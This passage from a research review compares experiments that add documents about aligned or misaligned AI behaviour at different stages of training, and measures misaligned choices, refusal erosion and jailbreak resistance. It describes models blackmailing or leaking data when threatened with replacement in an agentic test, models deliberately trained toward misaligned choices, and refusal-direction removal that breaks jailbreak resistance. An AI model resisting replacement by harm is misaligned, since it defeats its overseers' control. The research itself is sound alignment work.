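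The effect of filtering is probably real, but its meaning is unclear. The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as alarming text, so the result does not show that the alarming text did the damage. The unfiltered model's 45 per cent is also close to the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. The unfiltered model favoured one answer position more than the others did, but not enough to explain the gap. A model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent when both orders are averaged, so turning a true rate of 31 per cent into a measured 45 would require answering three quarters of the questions by position alone. The model would then pick the first option about 87 per cent of the time, whereas the base models picked it 40 to 60 per cent of the time with most prompts. Other kinds of indecision would not change how often the model picks the first option, so the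 unfiltered model may have had weaker preferences rather than worse ones.

Models that Tice and colleagues trained to study timing allow a cleaner comparison. They took two copies of the finished unfiltered base model and continued pretraining each for another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. One copy got alignment documents and the other got misalignment documents. Because the copies share all their earlier training, variation between separate pretraining runs can't explain a difference between them. The copy trained on misalignment documents chose the misaligned action on 73.5 per cent of matched questions and 67.9 per cent of held-out questions. The copy trained on alignment documents chose it on 0.9 and 0.6 per cent. At least for base models and this kind of test, the content of text about AI systems clearly changes what the model chooses, in both directions.

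### What remains after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3. It consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the matched questions. The last column shows the results with an added instruction telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

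| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| None, filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misalignment, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misalignment, last billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
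| Alignment, last billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Post-training reduced the 73-point difference between the two copies to about 30 points. The benefit of filtering shrank to 4 points, or 6 with the instruction, which is too little to distinguish from chance with one run of each. After post-training, adding filtering to alignment documents also gave no consistent benefit over the documents alone.

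All three models trained on alignment documents got worse during post-training, by 4 points when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and by 14 to 18 points when they were added late. Tice and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between their documents, which concern deception and the pursuit of power, and the safety examples in post-training, which concern toxic requests and dangerous information. If they are right, post-training on one kind of safety weakens the effect of earlier training on the other.

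The model trained on misalignment documents throughout pretraining had the highest misalignment rate of the original four before post-training, but the second lowest afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues had argued for 4chan text. But the models that got misalignment documents late show no such reversal, so the explanation would have to apply only to early or heavy exposure. The same model's misalignment rate had also fallen sharply in the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed, and the researchers found no obvious error in the set-up. Because there was only one run, it is at least as plausible that the reversal was a fluke as that it reflects a general rule.

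The gains came with some loss of capability. The average score over seven benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 per cent for the model given alignment documents throughout training, and to 47 per cent for the two given them late. Some scores fell further, by 11 points on both ARC Easy (school science) and PIQA (physical common sense). These falls may have little to do with alignment, because the model trained on misalignment documents lost 12 points on PIQA, while a filtered model with alignment documents lost none on PIQA but 11 on school maths.

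Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Each model's misalignment rate stayed close to its post-trained level, so the benefit of alignment documents survived this harmless fine-tuning, unlike the refusals in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. They then tested for emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and none was consistently less affected than the others. After the financial advice, for example, the model with alignment documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

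### Four objections

The synthetic documents closely resemble the test, so a better score may show only that the model has learned how such texts end. Tice and colleagues answer that the effect was equally large on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents. This rules out memorised scenarios, but the model may still have learned something narrower than good character, because a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on overlapping subjects, and the approved option nearly always accepts human control.

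An experiment with fiction by Tice and colleagues strengthens the objection. They replaced the alignment documents in midtraining with stories about kind and loyal AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The stories improved the scores far less than the documents did, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason. Much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, so their lower density of information could also explain the gap. On a personality questionnaire, the alignment documents lowered base models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed the broader traits. Post-training removed most of the difference.

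A second objection is that each condition had only one training run. Tice and colleagues reply that other research has found training to be fairly stable across seeds, and that they tested eight prompts and several checkpoints. Testing more prompts doesn't measure variation between runs. The better defence is that they used alignment documents at three stages, with both filtered and unfiltered text, and all six resulting base models scored below 10 per cent. Some of the six share a checkpoint, so they aren't independent repeats, but one unusual run can't explain all six scores, though it could still explain the reversal for misalignment documents.

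A two-choice test may also fail to predict what a model would do with real tools. Tice and colleagues agree that the test is simple but offer two checks. In the first, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be harmless and 99 per cent of the time when told to act misaligned, which shows that the misaligned option is easy to identify. In the second, models with emergent misalignment, which gave harmful answers in open conversation, also did much worse on the test. The second check is more useful because it links the test to behaviour outside it, but it covers only models whose misbehaviour is extreme.

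The post-training was also weaker than that of current assistants. It included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no examples aimed at deception or power-seeking. Olmo 3 7B, which had far more training of every kind but none of these documents, chose the misaligned option 15.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the models trained on them. The comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a developer can reach a similar score by other means. Tice and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the documents add anything to stronger post-training. The next section describes a follow-up that OpenAI has since run with the same documents.

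### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

The documents in this experiment describe AI systems from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added text written in the future assistant's own voice to the pretraining corpus. They started from the idea that a pretrained model can imitate many personas, each with consistent values, and that post-training builds the assistant from the personas the model has already learned, so their method teaches it a suitable one during pretraining.

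The researchers first wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and manipulation. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters then used this constitution to write comments, called reflections, on web pages. Each reflection is in the first person, averages 53 tokens and cites relevant articles by number. The researchers inserted it at a random point in the page, preceded by the marker that would later open the assistant's turn in conversation. They also prevented the model being pretrained from using the reflection when predicting the rest of the page, so that it learned the page as if nothing had interrupted it.

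About 10 per cent of documents received a reflection, and the reflections made up 0.55 per cent of the training tokens. Half of the annotated text, by tokens, came from pages that the harm classifier of Maini and colleagues had scored 3 or higher, and half came from a random sample of other pages. The classifier flagged many harmless pages. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked nearly a thousand pages with the maximum score and rated 61 per cent of them harmless. One of the controls, a model trained without the flagged pages, therefore lost mostly harmless text, so its lack of improvement is weak evidence about the effect of careful filtering.

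To test the effect of timing, Minder and colleagues trained an "early" model with reflections throughout pretraining and a "late" model with reflections only in the final stage. In that stage, the late model went through the annotated pages again but trained only on the reflections. Over the whole run, both models trained on the same set of tokens. A third model trained on the reflections at both times. These models and the controls without reflections then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations. The same Qwen model wrote the responses in the style of the reflections and cited the constitution in them. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens, and the smaller ones had 1.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens.

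The researchers tested the models in three main ways. In the first test, the model picks which of four actions fits the constitution, without seeing the constitution. In the second, it faces dilemmas between two actions, at least one of them risky, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial so that patients keep access to the drug. An audit found that only 43 per cent of the published labels for these dilemmas were clearly correct, so the researchers used only the dilemmas with those labels. The third is a set of eight jailbreak benchmarks. This table shows the early model's lead over the late one, in percentage points.

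| Test | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, hard questions | About 7 | 14 |
| Risky choices avoided in dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Jailbreaks resisted | Equal or slightly behind | Equal or slightly behind |

Judging by their choices across the dilemmas, the two larger models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model and the controls ranked learning and creativity highest. Every model with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the controls, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that early training is necessary for values but not for resistance to jailbreaks.

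The conclusion about values rests on fewer independent runs than it seems to. Just before the final stage, the late model branched from the ordinary control, and the model with reflections at both times branched from the early model. So the models with better values all share one pretraining run, and the models with worse values, apart from the filtered control, share another. A chance effect in either run would produce the same division. A gap of 19 points is probably too large to be chance, but the dilemma result appeared at only one scale. The constitution result is more secure because it appeared at both scales, in separate runs. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale comes from comparing two points, which differ in model size, tokens and the number of reflections.

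### When the values reach the assistant

The early model's advantage on dilemmas depended on post-training. When Minder and colleagues replaced the rewritten SFT answers with the original answers to the same prompts, early reflections gave little benefit over the control. They call the link between the persona from pretraining and the finished assistant "persona binding". This link failed when the SFT responses did not resemble the reflections. Using a different marker for the assistant's turn during SFT had a much smaller effect.

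One experiment shows directly that some of what a model learns in pretraining carries over. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited a given article of the constitution, then asked questions that should bring that article up. The control, which had never seen the article, never cited it. The early model still cited the missing articles at an average of 21 per cent of its usual rate, although it never cited one of the five, which was also rare in pretraining. The model could only have learned these citations in pretraining, but citing an article does not show that the model would act on it.

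Further training weakened the results unevenly. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, one set of direct harmful requests succeeded between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent, in models with and without reflections. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas also fell, but the early models kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples reversed nearly all of these changes.

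Changing the marker for the assistant's turn at test time had a similar effect, as did removing the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. Both destroyed resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most. The early models again scored higher on the value tests. Minder and colleagues take this to mean that values lie deeper in the model than refusals do. But the results may also differ because the jailbreak tests score text that the model writes, while the value tests compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers. There is also no obvious reason why removing a refusal direction would change which of two actions a model prefers. A test in which the model had to act on its values would be better evidence of depth.

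At the smaller scale, the researchers also varied the reflections. Third-person reflections and plain summaries of the page both left the model close to the control on the constitution test, so extra good-quality text does not explain the gain. Training on the reflections without the pages around them also removed most of the benefit.

### Early or late?

The two studies' results seem to differ for text added late in training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, alignment documents throughout pretraining lowered the misalignment rate by 21.7 points, measured after post-training and without the added instruction. Documents in the last billion tokens lowered it by 19.7 points (91 per cent as much), and documents spread through midtraining lowered it by 10.7 points (about half as much). With the instruction, documents in the last billion tokens achieved nearly 100 per cent of the full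 benefit, and those spread through midtraining achieved 81 per cent. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, late reflections achieved almost none of the full benefit on dilemmas.

Unequal exposure can't explain the disagreement between the two studies. Minder and colleagues matched the number of tokens exactly. Tice and colleagues trained their late models on 500 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the model trained on them throughout. Equal exposure would presumably have made late insertion look even better in their study and widened the disagreement.

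The studies measure different things, but that explains only part of their disagreement. Models resisted jailbreaks well when the reflections came late, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected refusals only when it came last. Sam and colleagues found no single best time to start adding their safety data. But Minder and colleagues' dilemmas and Tice and colleagues' questions both cover deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power, and on these similar outcomes the two studies' results point in opposite directions.

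The type of text is a more plausible explanation. The alignment documents show an AI system making almost the same choice as in the test, and a model can learn something that direct late in training. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, so the model has to generalise much further to apply them to a dilemma about a drug trial, and that may take longer training alongside many kinds of text. The fiction experiment fits this explanation, since stories that were less similar to the test had little effect when they were used only in midtraining. Nobody has tried using the same stories from the start of pretraining, which would test the explanation directly.

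Post-training may matter too, because the early advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the SFT responses matched the reflections. Tice and colleagues used a general-purpose post-training mixture with no special relation to their documents, so their base models might have had a similar early advantage that didn't carry over to the assistant. Both studies compare adding the special text throughout training with adding it at the end. Neither tested a model that received the text early and then stopped receiving it, so neither can show that the early part is sufficient.

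Adding documents late in training is the obvious choice for a developer who already has a base model. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for each billion tokens of synthetic text and needed only a billion tokens of further training. Adding reflections early requires a new pretraining run, and writing them took Minder and colleagues about 13,000 GPU hours, twice as many as pretraining their 3-billion-parameter model. The compute needed to write the reflections depends on the size of the corpus rather than the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model.

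A single experiment could settle most of the disagreement by adding documents or reflections either throughout pretraining or only in a late stage, with the same post-training and tests for every model. Each repeat would need three pretraining runs: one with documents throughout, one with reflections throughout, and one with neither, which both late-stage models could start from. At the 3-billion-parameter scale, three repeats would take about 57,000 GPU hours plus the late stages, roughly as much compute as three of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs.

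## Experiments that add documents between pretraining and post-training

Few research groups can pay for several pretraining runs, so most of them test documents on an existing base model. They train copies of the model on different documents and then give every copy the same post-training. The copies differ only in the documents and in the randomness of later training, so a large difference between the finished models probably comes from the documents.

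Adding documents after pretraining takes far less compute than pretraining a model. Tice and colleagues trained each of their main models on 550 billion tokens, while most of the experiments below add between 14 million and 1 billion. Researchers can therefore use larger models, and two of these experiments start from base models with more than 100 billion parameters.

Extra training on any text can change a model, so a good control is a copy of the model trained on an equal amount of unrelated text. Many researchers also mix the added documents with ordinary pretraining text, a practice called replay, to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. Some of the studies below skip one or both of these steps.

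The design cannot show what the same documents would do early in training, because every copy starts from the same fully pretrained model. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a late experiment could overstate what the documents can do, since a model may draw most on what it learned last. It could also understate it, since documents spread throughout pretraining might work better. Repeating the midtraining on the same base model shows how much the later stages vary, but not whether another base model would respond in the same way.

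### A worked example: how much refusal survives DPO

In the final-window experiment by Lu and colleagues, the branches split from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each branch trained on a different 500 million tokens of text, then went through the same SFT and DPO. The SFT data included refusals of harmful requests.

The researchers define refusal erosion as the drop in the refusal rate between the end of SFT and the end of the next stage. Protection is the erosion of the web-text branch minus the erosion of another branch:

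$$E(c) = R_{\text{SFT}}(c) - R_{\text{DPO}}(c), \qquad P(c) = E(\text{web}) - E(c)$$

$R_{\text{SFT}}(c)$ is the share of harmful requests that branch $c$ refuses after SFT, and $R_{\text{DPO}}(c)$ is the share it refuses after DPO. The table gives averages over three benchmarks and three seeds. Refusal rates are in per cent, and the other values are in percentage points.

| Last 500 million tokens | After SFT | After DPO | Erosion | Protection |
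|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5 | 57.3 | 32.2 | 0 |
| Safety text | 88.2 | 64.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| None (straight to SFT) | 87.6 | 49.8 | 37.8 | −5.6 |

After DPO, the safety branch's refusal rate was 6.9 points higher than the web branch's. It had started 1.3 points lower, so the protective effect, measured as the change in the gap, was 8.2 points. A developer comparing the two checkpoints after SFT would not have seen this difference.

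The control needs extra text too, because even ordinary web text seems to preserve some refusal behavior. The model that skipped the window (last row) lost the most refusal. Without the web branch, the safety text would have appeared to give 13.8 points of protection instead of 8.2.

Two branches trained on the same billion tokens of safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. DPO then reduced refusal by an average of 20.9 points in the branch that saw the safety text last and 35.9 points in the branch that saw the web text last. The 15-point difference must come from the order or from chance.

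The kind of text also mattered. The safety corpus contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers, criticism of those drafts and revised versions. A corpus of guidelines and discussion about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety corpus but gave no consistent protection, so the model trained on safety text probably did more than copy refusal phrases. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, and after DPO its branch's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's. With three seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the result leaves open whether only safety text works.

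Refusal also fell less in the safety branch than in the web branch during reinforcement learning. Training to compute greatest common divisors lowered refusal by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. A second arithmetic task lowered it by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. In Pythia, another 1-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points after training on web text and 10.5 points after training on safety text.

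A branch that keeps more refusals is not necessarily safer. On OR-Bench, the protection was 11.3 points for toxic requests and 13.5 points for harmless requests that look dangerous, so DPO also removed more needless refusals from the web branch. A harm classifier found at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers, perhaps because a 1-billion-parameter model often can't give much harmful help even when it stops refusing. In Pythia, the two branches refused harmless requests equally often after DPO, so the extra needless refusals may be avoidable.

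The three seeds repeat SFT and DPO but not the 500-million-token window, which had only one training run per branch. Two further runs make a fluke less likely: the Pythia experiment, and a safety branch that made one pass through its corpus instead of 2.3 and lost about as little refusal.

A bigger problem is that the protection shrinks as pretraining gets longer. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints, the protection fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. (The first figure is 9.1 and not 8.2 because these results include test prompts that overlap with the safety corpus.) Adding fewer tokens at the early checkpoint also weakened the protection, which was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost gone with 5 million.

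### Documents about the values a model should have

Other researchers write documents about the values they want a model to adopt. They usually start from a developer's description of intended behaviour, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, started from a weakness of fine-tuning: examples of good behaviour rarely reveal the reason for it. They wrote two specs with the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by affordability and the other by a preference for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American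 positions on economic and cultural questions.

They then tried the method on agentic misalignment, a test that Anthropic published in 2025. The model works as a company's email agent, receives messages indicating that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The spec for this experiment discussed fear of termination and explained why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers, with no tools or long tasks. The table gives misalignment rates in per cent.

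| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

These results are averages over four training seeds. For Qwen3, the last two rows are only 7 points apart, and the gap closed with more fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning on written reasoning brought the rate close to zero with or without the documents. In that model, the documents mainly reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, the two models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a given rate, although these comparisons use only one seed.

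Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained each rule and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions lowered the misalignment rate, but they differed more from each other in how often a model misused a safety rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, this rate was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

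Anthropic has trained its own models on similar documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) combined documents about Claude's constitution with stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, 14 million tokens of stories were enough to lower misalignment noticeably, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other test situations.

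The researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining. As evidence, they cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also report that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. But in the story experiment the control model had no document stage, so part of the improvement could come from extra training of any kind.

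A 2026 experiment also had some success with constitutional midtraining on Nemotron-3-Super, an open base model with 120 billion parameters. Here the control did train on ordinary text. The treated models trained on documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution, drawn from a corpus of 394 million tokens. Their blackmail rate was 18.5 percentage points lower than the control's after midtraining, 18.7 points lower after SFT and 17.5 points lower after further fine-tuning on school maths. SFT raised the blackmail rate in every model, treated or not.

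Other advantages disappeared after SFT. Right after midtraining, the treated models also did better when a user pressured them over two turns, when two values conflicted, and when the prompt suggested that nobody was watching. In its review of this work, *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) also describes the benefit as weaker after SFT when a model has to resist pressure or conflict. Pressure and conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the blackmail scenario also puts the model under pressure by threatening to replace it. The post-training was brief and included neither DPO nor reinforcement learning.

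### A null result after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with much less encouraging results. The researchers started with three copies of a base model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Using midtraining documents that Tice and colleagues had released, they trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems make the aligned choice, and a second on the same number of documents in which AI systems make the misaligned choice. The third copy skipped this stage. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

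| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst, with small differences |
| Seven chat tests | Aligned and misaligned documents about equal on five tests, each ahead on one |
| Tests with tools or code | No consistent order, and no significant difference on average |

The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations that had led earlier models to deceive, with personal details removed. The tests with tools and code measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. On most of the chat tests, reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did.

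Surprisingly, the copy trained on misaligned documents did at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained without added documents. OpenAI suggests that any text about misalignment makes the subject more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. The extra training might also have helped whatever its content. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would have distinguished between the two explanations. OpenAI also notes that it did not control for evaluation awareness.

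The null result also has limits. All three copies scored far higher on the multiple-choice questions than Tice and colleagues' models did, so the documents had less room to raise their scores. Each condition had only one run, which makes small effects hard to detect.

### When fine-tuning contradicts the documents

Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments to test which later training preserves the effect of midtraining. They invented a shipping world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can follow the Charter, a set of rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is, or Coin, the practice of choosing the cheapest crew. The Charter never mentions price. Because the world is fictional, the models had learned almost nothing about it in pretraining.

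The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control on unrelated text. After general instruction tuning, all three were fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and Coin lead to the same crew. The test used assignments in which they lead to different crews. In two variants, the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with assignments that clearly favour one side. The table shows the percentage of Charter choices each copy made.

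| Documents in midtraining | No clear examples | 164 Coin examples | 164 Charter examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated text | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Coin | 5 | 0 | 38 |

The documents determined the result in the first column, as they had in the cheese experiment. In the second column, a little contrary data cut the Charter copy's lead over the control from 53 points to 8.

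This is less surprising than the figure of 2 per cent suggests, because the 164 Coin examples are the only ones that distinguish between the two rules. Both rules give the same answer in the other 8,028, and a model that follows the Charter gets every Coin example wrong. The control also responded strongly to clear examples, and 164 Charter examples raised its rate by 40 points. The Charter documents had raised it by 53 points, but they contained 190 million tokens, while the examples contained at most about 180,000.

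Talking to the models would not have revealed the change. The copy with 164 Coin examples showed as much knowledge of the Charter as the copy without them, recited it as readily and stated the same preference for rules over profit, but it didn't act on the Charter when it assigned crews. It also followed the Charter less often as the Charter's choice became more expensive, whereas price had little effect on the choices of the copy without Coin examples.

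### Rules without examples, and rewards in place of examples

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they hope that a model will learn some rules from description alone. Baines and colleagues tested this by covering all seven of the Charter's clauses in the documents but only five in the fine-tuning examples, all of which now favoured the Charter. The documents made no difference for those five clauses, because even the control learned them from the examples. The documents raised the rate of correct choices for the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

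Even this gain depended partly on examples. About half of the documents contained worked assignments, and when the researchers replaced those for the two clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate test with Gemma 3 12B, Charter documents raised Charter choices from 22 to 65 per cent with worked assignments, but only to 37 per cent without worked assignments for any clause. So the documents seem to work partly as fine-tuning examples in another format.

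The result was worse in a second invented setting, where the documents described a fictional "Python 4" in which every line ends with two semicolons and some familiar operations work differently. Fine-tuning on four of its rules made models use four other rules less often than before, even though the documents had described all eight.

The researchers also replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. With examples, the Charter copy made the Charter choice 40 per cent of the time and the control 20 per cent, according to the paper's results table (the text gives a larger gain, of 34 per cent). With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the Charter copy's lead was only 8 points, and both copies mostly chose Coin. When the models reasoned in writing, the Charter copy started with a moderate lead, which shrank slightly during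 training. It often reasoned about the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them verbatim, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Any method that finds the right crew earns the same reward, and picking the lowest price is much simpler than applying the Charter, which may be why the models favoured Coin. The comparison isn't exact, because the Charter copy trained on 190 million tokens in midtraining and the control on 50 million.

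Most of these results come from one training run each, but the controls give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Four Gemma 3 27B controls, which differed only in how much unrelated text they had trained on, made the Charter choice in 26, 32, 40 and 43 per cent of cases after the same fine-tuning. The 11-point gain for undemonstrated clauses in this model is smaller than that 17-point spread, so it is weak evidence of an effect. The 34-point gain in GLM-4.5-Air and the fall from 90 to 13 per cent are much harder to attribute to chance.

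### Helpfulness training and coding training

The subject of later training may matter as much as its method. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a copy of Llama 3.1 8B already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals and trained it further on either general helpfulness data or coding data. A language-model judge then scored its answers to 30 questions involving animals.

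| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |

The paper proposes that helpfulness data interferes with compassion because both concern advice and opinions, while code uses different parts of what the model has learned. The large fall in the score after reinforcement learning on code does not fit this explanation well, though the score was still higher than after reinforcement learning on helpfulness.

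The study lacks the comparison model needed to test midtraining, a Llama model with the same later training but no compassion texts. Without it, we can't tell how much of the documents' effect survived, because helpfulness data might lower any model's score by the same amount. The helpfulness SFT also cut the score on the benchmark's control questions from 56 to 22 per cent, which suggests broader damage. On a second benchmark, which covers general moral reasoning, the coding-trained model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness-trained model in one run but only 2.8 points higher in another run on the same 67 English questions. The two kinds of reinforcement learning also used different reward models. It is plausible that related data does more damage than unrelated data, but this evidence for it is weak.

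### Why the results clash

The results conflict less when compared on the same tests. The positive results for spec and constitution documents come largely from blackmail and similar scenarios. OpenAI also used a blackmail scenario, and it was the only chat test on which training on aligned documents gave better results than either training on misaligned documents or adding no documents. This leaves open why the effect did not extend to OpenAI's other tests.

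The distance between the documents and the test matters and is the simplest explanation for the different results, but it doesn't separate the successes from the failures. OpenAI found the clearest effect on questions that closely matched the documents and no effect on average in tests with tools. The spec documents of Li, Wichers and colleagues discussed self-preservation, so they were close to the test in subject but not in format. The stories of Kutasov and colleagues were further from the test and still helped. Some of the documents in the experiment with the null result were about AI systems that monitor other AI systems, which is close in subject to a test of collusion between agents.

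The evidence is mixed on whether stated reasons work better than stories. In the comparison of specs, explanations reduced the misuse of rules more than subrules did, which gives some support to stating reasons. But stories alone helped in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, and the documents in the null result had no effect even though they explained why the AI avoided the alternative. Adding explicit reasoning to the documents in the 120-billion-parameter experiment also made no lasting difference, and Baines and colleagues found that general descriptions worked less well than worked examples. A good document probably needs both the reason and an example of acting on it.

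The amount of text explains even less. The successful spec documents came to 41 million tokens, about an eighth of what OpenAI used.

What happens after midtraining fits the results better. This table orders the experiments by how closely the later training agreed with the documents.

| Later training | Experiment | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the same values | Li, Wichers and colleagues | Large, including in tests with tools |
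| Fits the documents equally well as a rival rule | Baines and colleagues, no clear examples | Large |
| General chat data | Kutasov and colleagues; constitutional midtraining at 120 billion parameters | Less blackmail, but other gains lost in the larger open model |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, with reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Small, mostly on nearby questions |
| Contradicts the documents in 2 per cent of examples | Baines and colleagues, 164 Coin examples | Almost none |

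On this account, the documents give the model a possible explanation for the training examples that follow. If the examples fit the explanation, the model learns it and applies it to new situations. Later training on other subjects doesn't require the explanation, so the effect fades or persists only in some tests. A few clear counterexamples make another explanation fit better.

The account has gaps. Only the two Charter rows come from the same model, and the other rows differ in both the amount and the content of later training. OpenAI's reasoning training was probably far longer than the SFT in the 120-billion-parameter experiment, so length alone might explain the difference between those rows. Reinforcement learning may also weaken midtrained values more than SFT does, as the Charter and compassion experiments suggest, but Kutasov and colleagues report that their gains lasted through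 reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the control's behavior also improved during this stage, so the reinforcement learning may have reinforced the same values as the documents.

Developers who plan to use such documents will probably gain more from checking the later training data for contradictions than from writing more documents. When GLM-4.5-Air was later trained on the 164 Coin examples, increasing the Charter documents from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raised the share of Charter choices from 13 to 17 per cent. Without the Coin examples, the share was 90 per cent with only 190 million tokens of Charter documents.

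## Experiments that change the supervised fine-tuning data

A few fine-tuning examples can cancel the effect of midtraining documents, as the 164 Coin examples did, and fine-tuning data also directly affects refusals. Experiments at this stage take little compute. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), SFT of the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took six hours on 32 GPUs, so a research group can test several amounts of data and run several controls. Some experiments start from a base model and add or remove safety examples. Others start from an assistant that already refuses harmful requests and train it further, often on data unrelated to safety.

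### How many safety examples a model needs

In 2023, the data used to teach many open models to follow instructions contained no deliberate safety examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe response, usually a refusal, written by GPT-3.5.

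The model trained without safety examples responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples began to lower harmfulness scores, and 500 to 1,000 examples, about 2 to 5 per cent of the training set, were enough for a large reduction. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, however many safety examples were added. Results were similar for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

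Over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. After training on 2,000 of them, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest. The test is too small to show how many examples it takes for the problem to begin. The cause may be that alarming words in the training data nearly always came with a refusal, so a model could fit the data by refusing whenever it met those words. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the data needed more harmless requests that look dangerous.

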